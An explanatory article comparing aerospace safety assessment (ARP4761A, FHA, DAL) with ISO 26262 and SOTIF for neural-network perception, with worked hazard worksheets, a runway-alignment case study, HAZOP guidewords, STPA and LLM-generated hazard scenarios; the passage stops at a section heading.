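# Combining aerospace safety assessment with ISO 26262 for machine-learning-based vehicles and aircraft

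## How aircraft and cars are assessed for safety, and what machine learning changes

In a safety assessment, a manufacturer identifies how a vehicle or aircraft could hurt people, decides how rare or how well guarded against each possibility has to be, and gathers evidence that the finished design stays within those limits. Makers of civil aircraft follow two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then decides whether to certify the aircraft. Car makers follow ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Engineers of driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft now draw on both methods to assess functions that a neural network learns from examples, such as finding a pedestrian or a runway in a camera image. Neither method was written for functions learned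 this way.

The two methods differ in legal weight. A large aeroplane cannot enter service until the authority has found that its systems comply with the airworthiness rules, and following the SAE documents is one recognised way to show this. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), nobody certifies a car's equipment as such. A new model has to conform to national and international norms, but manufacturers adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily, at least partly for commercial advantage.

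### The aerospace sequence

The rule behind the aerospace sequence is section 25.1309 of the US regulations for large aeroplanes. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA advisory circular, explains how to comply with it. The principle is that the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure has to be. Designers must also assume that any single component will fail on any given flight, however reliable it is, and make sure that the result is not catastrophic.

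SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), known as ARP4754B, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems as a whole. Separate documents cover software (DO-178C) and electronic hardware (DO-254). The safety assessment itself is covered in ARP4761A, SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023). SAE issued the current versions of both ARPs on 20 December 2023.

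The safety assessment starts with a functional hazard assessment (FHA) of the whole aircraft. Analysts take each of the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on the runway or keeping the cabin pressurised, and ask what would happen if the aircraft lost the function or performed it wrongly. Each answer is a failure condition, which is a state that has an adverse effect on the aircraft or the people in or near it and is caused by one or more failures or errors. At this level the list does not depend on how the functions will be implemented, so analysts can write it before the designers have decided. The analysts then repeat the exercise for the functions of each system. Here they also consider combinations of failure conditions, because conditions that are minor individually can be catastrophic together.

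The FAA gives the example of a predictive windshear system, which warns the crew of violent changes in wind ahead. The system may contain very complicated software, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. An analyst can list these failures without understanding the code, and could do the same for a neural network.

The FHA assigns each failure condition a severity class. This class determines the highest acceptable probability of the condition, usually per flight hour, and the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously the developers have to work. The FHA does not cover how flights go wrong in daily operation. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from operational hazard analysis, which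 examines how weather, air traffic control, airspace and crew behaviour combine, and treats the two as complementary.

Once engineers have a proposed architecture, they carry out the preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA). They work down from each serious failure condition, often using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. They then derive safety requirements, such as a backup for a channel, separate power supplies for two computers, or a maximum failure rate for a sensor.

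Fault tree analysis multiplies the probabilities of separate failures, which is valid only if the failures are independent. So analysts also check whether failures could be linked by equipment sitting close together in one zone of the aircraft, by outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, or by mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that every channel might share. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent.

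The final system safety assessment (SSA) comes when the design is settled. For each system, the applicant shows that the implementation meets the requirements from the earlier steps. An aircraft safety assessment then uses all the SSAs to check the aeroplane as a whole. Here, SSA always means the last step for one system, but the FAA's preamble to its 2024 rule uses "system safety assessment" for the entire process, from identifying risks to showing that the systems meet their safety requirements (Federal Register, 2024).

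### The ISO 26262 sequence

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. The first edition, published in 2011, applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), applies to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. The standard covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems.

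To assess automatic emergency braking, for example, a team first writes an item definition, which states what the system does for the vehicle, where its boundaries lie and which other systems it depends on. The team then carries out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). It identifies how the system could malfunction, pairs each malfunction with driving situations, and rates each pair by the severity of the harm, exposure (how often the situation comes up) and controllability (whether the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm). It sets a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the vehicle shall not brake hard without cause", and assigns an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. If the risk is low enough, the rating is QM, meaning that ordinary quality management is sufficient.

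The functional safety concept specifies the functions needed to meet the safety goal. The team might decide that a second sensor has to confirm the obstacle, or that the software may command full braking only for a limited time. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) treats this as more a design step than an assessment step, but says assessors should review it. Developers then break the concept down into technical requirements, build hardware and software to meet them, and test each level against the requirements it came from.

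Safety validation is the last step. Engineers examine and test the complete vehicle in its intended uses to show that the safety goals "are sufficient and have been achieved", as Ploeg and colleagues quote the standard. Because the goals must be sufficient as well as achieved, a vehicle can meet every goal and still fail validation if the goals were the wrong ones.

Both processes follow a V, from the whole down to the parts and back up. Aerospace analysts start with everything the aircraft does, while a car team starts with one item, often a supplier's product. ISO 26262 has no step equivalent to the functional hazard assessment (FHA) of the complete aircraft.

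### Two vocabularies

Much of the trouble in combining the methods comes from terminology. Some pairs of aerospace and automotive terms match well enough for practical purposes, but others only seem to match, and two of the most misleading pairs are spelled the same or almost the same.

| Aerospace | ISO 26262 | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional hazard assessment (FHA) | Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) | Roughly |
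| Failure condition | Hazard | No: "hazardous event" is closer |
| Quantitative safety objective | Safety goal | No: the objective is a probability, the goal a requirement in words |
| Preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA) | Functional and technical safety concepts | Roughly |
| System safety assessment (SSA) | Verification and safety validation | Partly: validation also puts the goals themselves to the test |
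| Development assurance level (DAL), E to A | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), A to D | No |
| Development error | Systematic fault | Roughly |
| Item: a piece of hardware or software at the bottom of the architecture | Item: the whole system under assessment | No |
| Exposure time: how long a failure may go unnoticed | Exposure: how often a driving situation arises | No |

In ISO 26262, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as unintended braking. The analyst then combines the hazard with a driving situation, such as a motorway in dense traffic, to form a hazardous event, and rates that event. An aerospace failure condition already includes the phase of flight, adverse weather and the effect on the people aboard. Copying failure conditions into the hazard column of an ISO 26262 hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) therefore counts the situation twice. ISO 26262 hazards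 copied into an aerospace assessment can't be given a severity, because they don't include the situation.

DAL and ASIL are easy to confuse, and the confusion is harmful. Their letters run in opposite directions, with DAL A the strictest level and ASIL A the most lenient. An aerospace function gets its DAL from the severity of its worst failure condition, with some allowance for the architecture. An ASIL also depends on exposure and controllability, so a failure that could kill everyone in the car may be rated ASIL D, lower, or even QM if the situation is very rare and most drivers would cope. A DAL covers only development errors, and the permitted rate of hardware failure is set separately. An ASIL governs the rigour of development and, at the higher levels, also brings target values for random hardware failures. A conversion table that equates DAL A with ASIL D therefore correctly matches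 the strictest levels, but it misses most of the other differences.

### What both methods assume about software

If emergency braking does not react to a pedestrian, the cause may be a random hardware failure, such as a memory chip in the camera failing after four years. Engineers cannot predict when a particular chip will fail, but across a large fleet such chips fail at a fairly steady rate. Engineers can measure that rate, enter it in a fault tree and add a second camera in case the first one fails.

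The cause may instead be a development error, such as a speed threshold written in the wrong unit or requirements that omit the case of a pedestrian behind a parked van. Every car of the model then has the error from its first day, and the error appears whenever the inputs trigger it. A second copy of the same software does not help. A failure rate does not help either, because the FAA offers its probability figures only for contributors that are "statistically controllable".

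In simple systems, developers used to find such errors by exhaustive testing. For complex or highly integrated systems, the FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing is either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. Developers instead use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to establish that the errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. In practice, engineers trace each requirement down to the code and to a test, and trace the code back up to the requirements. According to the summary by Delseny and colleagues, the software principles of ISO 26262 are much the same, with cascading levels of requirements, traceability, tests at several levels and control over every version.

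These assessments assume, usually without stating it, that when software does the wrong thing, a person made a mistake that someone else can find by looking carefully enough. Software does not wear out, so the mistake must be either in the specification of what the software should do or in its implementation.

### Where a trained network departs from it

Engineers train neural networks to recognise pedestrians because they cannot state the rule for doing so. They collect labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its answers on those images are mostly right. Delseny and colleagues point out that the network's behaviour comes from data, whereas that of classical software comes from instructions. Engineers can trace a requirement to detect pedestrians only as far as the network's millions of parameters, because no particular group of them handles, for example,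 people with umbrellas.

The same authors separate three sources of inaccuracy that are built into learning. Call the ideal behaviour $f$. The kind of network that the engineers have picked can get only so close to it, and the best it could ever do is $h_{\theta^*}$. The training images are a sample of the world, and the best network for that sample, $h_{\hat\theta}$, is not quite the best for the world. Training may then stop short of even that, at $h_{\theta'}$. If $d$ measures the distance between two behaviours, the network in the car can be as far from the ideal as the three gaps combined:

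$$d(f,h_{\theta'}) \le d(f,h_{\theta^*}) + d(h_{\theta^*},h_{\hat\theta}) + d(h_{\hat\theta},h_{\theta'})$$

Statisticians call these gaps approximation, estimation and optimisation error, but they are not errors in the FAA's sense, because they can arise without anyone making a mistake. Even if a team chooses a sensible network, labels every image correctly and runs the training without a fault, the product will still miss some pedestrians.

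This is insufficient performance, which fits neither of the older categories, development errors and hardware failures. Development assurance is supposed to end with the errors identified and corrected, but here the developers know that misses remain, cannot list them, and may cause new ones when they retrain the network to remove the old. A miss also differs from a hardware failure such as a broken chip, because once the parameters are fixed after training, the same image gives the same wrong answer every time, on every car. Only the scene in front of the camera varies, so a miss rate is meaningful only for a stated mix of conditions. A rate measured in Singapore at noon is a poor guide to the rate in Norway in December.

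The car industry had run into this problem with ordinary sensors. ISO (2011) stated that the first edition of ISO 26262 did not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when everything works. According to Delseny and colleagues, the people revising the standard between 2016 and 2018 recognised that a limitation of the equipment could violate a safety goal even when nothing in the vehicle had failed. A separate group took up the matter, and its work led to ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262.

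Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines as "the absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies". The insufficiency may lie in the specification, if the designers did not foresee a situation or asked for the wrong behaviour in it, or in performance, if the sensors or algorithms cannot meet a sound specification. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes faults covered by ISO 26262. Ploeg and colleagues distinguish functional safety, which concerns malfunctioning parts within the system, from SOTIF, which concerns outside conditions that the system may misread. Their examples of the latter are radar "ghosts", which are echoes from objects that are not there, and a camera blinded by low sun. Neither example involves machine learning,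 but a neural network's missed detections belong in the same class. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

Aviation has no separate standard of this kind among its core safety documents, though the idea is present. Section 25.1309(a) requires an applicant to show that equipment works properly in all the conditions for which the aircraft is approved, and the FAA wants an FHA to consider "normal system responses to unusual and abnormal external factors". This is manageable for a pressure sensor, because a few physical quantities describe everything it will meet, but the conditions for a camera and a neural network include anything that can appear in an image. Delseny and colleagues, who include engineers from Airbus, Safran and Thales, accept that existing aviation standards do not cover the distinctive features of machine learning well.

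### Why engineers combine the methods

The main reason is the absence of a driver. When a driver-assistance system detects its own fault, it can usually switch off and sound a warning, and a person takes over. The risk is rated lower in the HARA, under controllability, because that person can intervene. A driverless car at motorway speed has nobody to take over, so switching off the steering is unsafe. The function has to continue, perhaps in a reduced form, until the car has stopped somewhere safe.

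Aerospace engineers have worked under this constraint for decades, because an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air when something fails. Backup systems that keep a function running after a failure are a standard technique in what the FAA calls fail-safe design. Car engineers often use "fail-safe" to mean that a system shuts down harmlessly, and "fail-operational" to mean that it keeps working. Aerospace engineers also search for common causes of failure, because a backup is useful only if it does not fail along with the system it backs up.

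Aircraft developers also have reasons to borrow from the car industry. Makers of drones and small electric aircraft would like to buy sensors and processors that car suppliers already produce in large numbers, but these parts tend to come with ISO 26262 evidence rather than the kind aviation authorities are used to. Car developers have also had to think harder about cameras and learned perception in cluttered surroundings, which led to SOTIF. The aviation documents leave some room for borrowing. SAE International notes that other processes may be equally effective, and that its own may serve in many other applications.

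Aerospace practice does not fully solve the problem of the missing driver, however, because it also relies on a human. Delseny and colleagues describe the pilot as the last resort in an abnormal situation. When applicants judge how severe a failure is, the FAA lets them take into account the crew's ability to recognise it and respond, although not as a substitute for proper design. Applicants cannot do this for an aircraft without a pilot, just as the assessment of a driverless car cannot count on a driver to control hazards. Failure conditions that were tolerable with a crew on board may therefore be classified as more severe.

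## Listing the functions and finding their hazards

In both aerospace and automotive analyses, analysts first list what the vehicle does, then use a table to record what could go wrong. A team that must satisfy both methods can keep one table, as long as its columns separate the things that the two methods combine differently.

In an invented example, a driverless shuttle carries passengers, some of them standing, round a town centre at up to 30 km/h. A neural network finds people in the front-camera images, and a planner, which is conventional software, applies the brakes if anyone is in the way. Nobody on board can drive. The makers specify an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the shuttle has to work: one fixed route, by day or under street lighting, in dry weather or light rain.

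The shuttle's functions include following the route, detecting people in its path, stopping, and opening the doors. Analysts word each function without naming the equipment ("detect people in the path" rather than "run the camera network"). They also list what one system supplies to another. For example, if the wheel sensors give the planner too low a speed, the planner will brake too late, even for a person the camera network has detected.

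### The columns of a shared worksheet

The worksheet in Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, is a good starting point and follows the aerospace guideline ARP4761. It lists each function, then its possible failures. A function can stop altogether (total loss) or in part, as when one of several cameras fails. It can also keep running but give wrong results, which is a malfunction. Analysts treat malfunctions that a monitor or a person notices separately from undetected ones, because the vehicle or its crew can respond only to the first kind.

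The next column holds the flight phase or driving situation. If the severity of a failure differs between phases, Paul and colleagues give each phase its own line. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén show why in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, using an imaginary landing aid, a set of neural networks that finds runway lights and markings for a pilot in fog. They rate the failure minor if the aid has found nothing by the height at which the pilot must decide whether to continue; the pilot then climbs away and tries again. They rate it major if the aid loses the runway below that height, and hazardous, one class below catastrophic, if this happens in the last 100 feet. The pilot responds the same way each time, but has less and less room to do so. The only failure they rate catastrophic is one in which the aid matches what it has detected to the wrong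 object in its airport database and the pilot, who cannot tell, follows it towards the ground.

The effect column describes what happens to the vehicle and to people. Aerospace worksheets usually cover the aircraft, its crew and its occupants. For a town shuttle, the analyst must also include people outside the vehicle, who are in more danger than the passengers. The next column gives the severity, with the reason for the rating beside it. The last column names the analysis or test that will show the risk is under control. Filling in this column early exposes failures that nobody yet knows how to test for.

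Because the failure, situation and effect have separate cells, analysts can read off either a failure condition or a hazardous event without counting the situation twice. The ISO 26262 analyst also needs columns for exposure and controllability, which stay empty until the team rates the hazards.

### What learned perception adds

The severity column needs no change for a neural network. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, applied the US military version of the analysis to an imaginary pair of delivery robots and found no gap in how it identifies safety-critical functions. A parcel delivered to the wrong person does the same harm whether a neural network or conventional code selected the recipient. They added three columns to record whether the function is learned from data,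 why conventional code would not suffice, and why no person or conventional device can check the result.

Those columns help a team decide whether to use a network at all. They do not describe how a network goes wrong, and for that the worksheet needs a column for triggers, with three kinds of entry besides ordinary faults:

- Environmental triggers are conditions such as low sun, reflections on a wet road or a person half hidden by a van. They can occur well inside the ODD.
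- Inputs from outside the ODD, such as heavy snow for the shuttle, take the network beyond the conditions its developers prepared it for, often with no warning in its output.
- Some wrong outputs have no fault behind them and no trigger that anyone can name. The image looks ordinary, everything works, and the network still misses the person.

To fill in the effects, the analyst needs to know how early the shuttle must detect someone. Suppose that it brakes at 4 m/s², starting half a second after the network first reports a person. At 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, it stops in

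$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 8.3 \times 0.5 + \frac{8.3^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 13\ \text{m}$$

Four rows for the function "detect people in the path" could then look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Failure | Situation | Trigger | Effect | Worst harm | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, detected | Any street on the route | Fault: the cameras lose power | Shuttle brakes to a halt and blocks the lane | A standing passenger falls | Cut the power on a test track |
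| Partial loss, undetected: no report of anyone beyond 8 m | Person on a crossing | Outside the ODD: heavy snow | Braking starts too late; impact at about 22 km/h | Pedestrian dies | Show that the shuttle detects snow and ends its service |
| Undetected malfunction: person missed | Person on a crossing | No fault, inside the ODD: low sun behind dark clothing | No braking | Pedestrian dies | Test images of this condition; a dummy on a track |
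| Undetected malfunction: report of a person who is not there | Cyclist close behind | No fault, inside the ODD: life-size figure on a poster | Hard braking | Cyclist or standing passenger badly hurt | Count false alarms in recordings of the route |

The table describes harm in plain words because the formal ratings come later. An analyst with no knowledge of machine learning could have written the first row. The snow row leads to a requirement for something other than the network to detect snow and take the shuttle out of service. More training may make missed pedestrians rarer, but the hazard will stay in the table. Reducing it also conflicts with reducing the poster hazard, because if the network reports people more readily, it will miss fewer pedestrians but the shuttle will brake for more posters.

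A worksheet can list only the triggers that somebody has thought of. Delseny and colleagues describe how the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether anyone knew of them beforehand. Low sun is a known unsafe scenario. Unknown unsafe scenarios are missing from the worksheet, and the standard allows for the fact that some will remain for which the developers had no training data. It calls for a process that reduces their number and effect.

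### A worked case: an aircraft that steers itself along the runway

The study by Paul and colleagues is the fullest published example of such a worksheet for a neural network in an aircraft. Engineers at GE carried it out for the FAA, though it is not FAA policy. They wanted a demanding test for a safety argument based on Overarching Properties, three general claims that must be true of a product. They chose a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown, for example when the pilots are incapacitated.

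The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, which consists of an input filter and a neural network. The filter is meant to reject images unlike those in the training data. The network uses each remaining image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and the runway. The flight management system takes the three pairs of estimates, decides on a correction and sends it to the autopilot.

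The analysts list loss of lateral steering and incorrect lateral steering as failure conditions for the whole system. One level down, for the three perception units together, they list loss of the correction data and "hazardously misleading" correction data. They rate all four conditions catastrophic during landing and assign the strictest development assurance level, A. They assume the same level whether or not a human can override the autopilot, which is a reasonable way to make a research case more demanding. A real assessment would need a fuller explanation in the justification column, which here says essentially that the aircraft can no longer land safely.

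The familiar aerospace method has supplied everything up to this point, and no row depends on the system being a neural network. The next level down has two rows that do:

- A robustness failure occurs when ordinary disturbances that the training data lacked, such as noise, tilt or stretching of the image, lead the network to give a wrong position or angle.
- An out-of-distribution failure occurs when the inputs change in nature, for instance after a new sensor or a recalibration. The filter rejects the images and the network gives no output.

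The first can therefore produce misleading data and the second a loss of data, which connects the network to the catastrophic conditions above it. The second also assumes that the filter works. If the filter lets an unfamiliar image through, the network gives a wrong answer instead of none. Paul and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive. They also count a wrong answer to a normal but previously unseen image as a failure condition, even though the network's developers would not call it a fault. A conventional analyst might resist this choice.

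Two requirements follow. The training data must include every known non-adversarial variation of the input that can affect the output in foreseeable operation. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check cannot detect a failure in which all three networks give the same wrong answer, which is possible because networks trained on similar data can make correlated errors.

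The study used a small public model and its data. The images come from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna 208B as it moves along a single runway at Grant County International Airport. The model's developers cropped each image and reduced it to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They trained one network on 179,327 images from all conditions and four others on a single condition each. The table gives each network's mean squared error on the test images, where lower is better.

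| Training images | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.27 | 3.91 | 3.27 | 68.90 |
| Morning only | 4.74 | 2.32 | 2.94 | 103.40 |
| Overcast only | 3.88 | 2.62 | 1.17 | 78.47 |
| Night only | 71.08 | 69.61 | 58.09 | 21.59 |
| All conditions | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.73 | 15.74 |

Networks never trained on night images do very badly at night. Training on all conditions removes most of that error, but the remaining loss at night is still four to six times the loss in the other conditions. More night images might not close the gap, because the network trained only on night images does worse at night (21.59) than the one trained on all conditions. Darkness seems to be inherently harder, at least for a network this small working from 128 grey pixels.

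The worksheet's phase column therefore needs separate lines for landing by day and landing at night, because the same failure is more likely in one than in the other. The figures cannot go into a fault tree because they are averages that combine errors in distance and angle, whereas the safety case depends on how often a single error is large enough to put a wheel off the runway. The study also has no test images for the nose and left-wing cameras.

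### Finding the rows: guidewords for perception

"Loss" and "malfunction" are broad prompts for something as detailed as a camera image. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) offers more specific ones by adapting HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies guidewords such as "more", "less" or "reverse" to the flow through each pipe. Molloy and McDermid apply guidewords to the flow of information about the scene instead.

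They look for what they call a hazardous internal system state. The planner in a driverless vehicle acts on a model of the world built by perception, and it has nothing else to check that model against. If the model differs significantly from reality, even a planner that works correctly can drive into someone. The difference has to be significant because every such model is a little late and imprecise.

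The two authors start with the eleven standard guidewords, drop "before" and "after", which concern order, and add "intermittent". "No" means the system missed a relevant object, and "as well as" means it detected an object that is not there. "Other than" means it misclassified an object, as when a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. For "more", they give the example of an aircraft taxiing system that detected the joints in the concrete in addition to the painted lines.

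"Late" and "intermittent" both describe how an Uber test car's software failed before the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. Until then its classification of her kept changing, and at each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she was crossing the road. A team that asks only whether the shuttle can fail to detect a person would not find this hazard, because the Uber system did detect Herzberg. The danger came from the unstable classification combined with the design decision to discard her earlier movement.

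The longest example is a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane. Molloy and McDermid list the information the function needs, including the drivable area, the lane markings, the car's position and angle in the lane, and the curvature of the road now and further ahead. They apply the guidewords to each item in three situations: motorway, main road and town. If the system reports the bend ahead as sharper than it is, the car slows more than necessary and other vehicles cut in front of it. If it reports the bend as gentler, the car enters too fast and may drift across lanes on a motorway or into oncoming traffic on a main road.

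A perception error can make a vehicle take a bend too fast even when its planner makes no mistake. The sideways acceleration in a bend is $a = v^2/r$, where $v$ is the speed and $r$ the radius, and Molloy and McDermid take 3 m/s² as the normal limit. Suppose the camera reports a radius of 300 m for a bend whose true radius is 200 m. The planner calculates that 30 m/s (108 km/h) is acceptable, since 30²/300 = 3. The actual acceleration at that speed is 30²/200 = 4.5 m/s², which is 50% above the limit.

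The method is laborious, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Molloy and McDermid answer that considering "less" often adds nothing after considering "no", and that manufacturers could share the analysis of standard functions, as aircraft makers do with their lists of known hazards. Some may object that competent designers would find these problems anyway, but they reply that such malfunctions are already present in cars on the road. A second reader still needs to check the analysis. Their table for emergency braking says that the car brakes too early when the radar overstates the distance to an obstacle, and too late when the radar understates it. These consequences look swapped, since a car that places the obstacle too far away will brake late.

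### Joining faults and insufficiencies in one analysis

With guidewords and triggers, the worksheet now includes both faults and insufficiencies. If one team handled the faults under ISO 26262 and another handled the insufficiencies under ISO 21448, they would miss accidents caused by a fault and an insufficiency together, such as when a network misses a pedestrian in low sun and the backup sensor has failed.

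Marc Zeller of Siemens has worked on this with PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle. It has distance sensors, a camera with a neural network that detects obstacles, and a function that brakes to avoid collisions even when its remote driver commands otherwise. In *PANORover*, Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck (2021) first placed both kinds of cause in an ordinary component fault tree, which has a section for each component. The analyst connects the sections in the same way as the components. Zeller later gave the insufficiencies their own symbol, the "deficiency", in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*. A deficiency combines a weakness of the function with the condition that triggers it, and an example would be "poor contrast detection, with low sun".

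The analysis covers two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, which match the missed pedestrian and the poster in the shuttle's worksheet. For each hazard, the analyst looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause it. If a single deficiency forms a cut set, no safeguard prevents it from causing the hazard. If the shuttle has only cameras, "person missed in low sun" is a cut set by itself. If it also has a radar, the smallest cut sets containing that miss pair it with either "radar fails" or "radar misses the person too". The tree shows where a safeguard is missing, even when the frequency of low sun is unknown.

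Zeller reports that the method showed where safeguards were missing and let different experts write the sections for their own components. He also notes that there is no accepted way yet to assign a probability to a deficiency, so the trees allow only qualitative analysis. Different driving scenarios can lead to different hazards with different causes, which makes the trees more complex. In some cases he thinks it better to draw the weakness and its trigger as separate events, presumably because one trigger, such as fog, can affect several components at once. The toy vehicle was also an easy test. A German project on driverless regional trains, with 16 partners and a budget of €23 million, adopted the method for obstacle detection.

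### Hazards that no single row contains

All of this work starts from a function that fails or falls short, and critics object to that starting point. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that traditional techniques such as fault trees and HAZOP treat an accident as a chain of failures. She and her colleagues hold that in complex systems, people can die even when every component does what its specification requires.

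In 2008, for example, a tyre burst on a Learjet 60 during take-off at Columbia, South Carolina, and the crew tried to stop. The burst had damaged the sensors that confirm the landing gear is on the ground. The software blocked reverse thrust without that confirmation, which is a sensible rule in flight. On the runway, the rule kept the crew from using reverse thrust to slow the aircraft, and four people died in the accident.

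The shuttle could have a similar problem without any damage. It halts for a pedestrian, and the door controller, which releases the doors whenever the speed is zero, unlocks them. A passenger mistakes the halt for a scheduled stop and starts to climb out. The pedestrian moves on, the planner finds the path clear, and the shuttle pulls away. Detection, braking, doors and planning have all met their specifications, so a worksheet that covers each function separately may have no row for this hazard.

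Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands what, and what information comes back. Third, they ask when each command would be unsafe: if the controller does not give it, if the controller gives it, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. Fourth, they look for scenarios in which this could happen, including those where the controller's model of the situation is wrong. Asking when it would be unsafe to give the shuttle's command "move off" helps the analysts identify the danger to the passenger in the doorway, because they have to ask what information the planner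 has about the doors.

The direct evidence for STPA comes from the wheel brake system that ARP4761 uses as an example. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* applies both methods to this system and argues that the ARP4761 process is of limited use for complex, software-intensive aircraft. The longer MIT report on the same work, as quoted in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, concludes that STPA identified hazards that the ARP4761 process omitted, particularly those associated with software and human factors. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because advocates of STPA made the comparison and used a teaching example from the earlier edition of the guideline, not an experienced team's assessment of a real aircraft.

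Defenders of the aerospace process can also say that it is broader than the objection assumes. Its analysts consider combinations of failure conditions and check specifically for outside events such as a burst tyre, so a thorough assessment should have found the Learjet's weakness. The shuttle's doors are a harder case for defenders, since nothing there has failed. STPA also has a limitation. It yields no probabilities, so an authority cannot use it to determine whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough.

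In practice, the debate has moved from replacing established safety methods with STPA to combining them. In *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (2025), John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the handbook, presents AIR6913, SAE's guidance on STPA for civil aircraft, as a supplement for companies that already use ARP4761 or ARP4754. According to Thomas, it recommends that they apply the methods "to support each other". Specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA have jointly evaluated STPA for safety assessment and certification. For cars, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* (2022) describes how to use STPA within a safety assessment. Guidance from the German car industry's association, VDA (2025), lists STPA as a separate method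 alongside HARA, HAZOP and SOTIF.

This division also suits learned perception. STPA can show that the planner is dangerous whenever it wrongly treats the path as clear, but it is much less useful for finding which images will cause the network to make errors. Molloy and McDermid see merit in STPA for the whole vehicle but prefer to follow the flow of information when they analyse sensing, and they report difficulties in applying STPA where a driver and a machine share control. For the shuttle, a team could run STPA on the whole vehicle and its passengers, use the guidewords on the cameras and network, and record both sets of results in the worksheet. The doorway scenario then gets its own row, with "planner moves off while a passenger is in the doorway" as the failure and "none" under faults.

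### Scenarios from a language model

Every technique described so far depends on the imagination of the people doing the analysis. Language models can help them think of more hazards with little extra effort. Mascia and colleagues built HaGen, a tool that writes hazard scenarios for aviation operations, drawing on confidential reports that pilots, controllers and others send to NASA. The analyst names an outcome, such as an emergency landing, and the model returns a set of factors (weather, light, phase of flight, failed component, human error) and a short story that connects them. The tool then links each scenario to the most similar real reports so that a reviewer can compare them.

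The tool also gives each combination a plausibility score. For a scenario with $p$ causes, let $\delta_k$ be the number of different groups of $k$ causes that have occurred at least once with that outcome. The score is

$$\pi = \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{\delta_k}{\binom{p}{k}}$$

Suppose a scenario combines icing with a radio failure, and each has led to an emergency landing before, but never together. The score is 2/2 for the individual conditions plus 0/1 for the pair, which gives 1 out of a possible 2. The score measures whether something has happened, not how often, so copying it into the worksheet as a probability would be a serious mistake.

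Mascia and colleagues tested three small open models on a sample of 9,964 reports, holding back a fifth for comparison. In the configuration they judged best, 13% of the scenarios were invalid, for example because they had the wrong outcome or used categories that do not exist. Simple fine-tuning made most configurations worse, and in one case 98% of the scenarios were invalid. In a second version, a search algorithm chose the factors and the language model wrote only the story, which eliminated the invalid combinations. Larger and newer models would probably follow the format better, but the limits of the data are harder to overcome. People file these reports voluntarily, about events that they noticed and survived, so catastrophes are underrepresented. The researchers also measured realism by similarity to past reports, so a sound scenario that nobody has reported scores poorly.

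Analysts can use the generated factors as possible entries for the situation column, and the stories to help think through an effect. Mascia and colleagues leave it to qualified people to decide whether a scenario is credible, classify its severity and decide whether it enters the hazard log. For the shuttle, a model might generate a market day with awnings over the pavement, low sun and a child behind a stall. Someone who knows the route still has to judge whether the stalls stand that close to the road.

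## Rating each hazard and setting its failure-rate target

The shuttle's worksheet describes each harm in plain words, but the team still has to decide how serious each one is and how rare it must be. The two methods conflict most sharply at this step. An aerospace analyst rates a hazard by its worst credible effect, while ISO 26262 also allows a lower rating when the situation is rare or people can avoid the harm.

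### The aerospace scale

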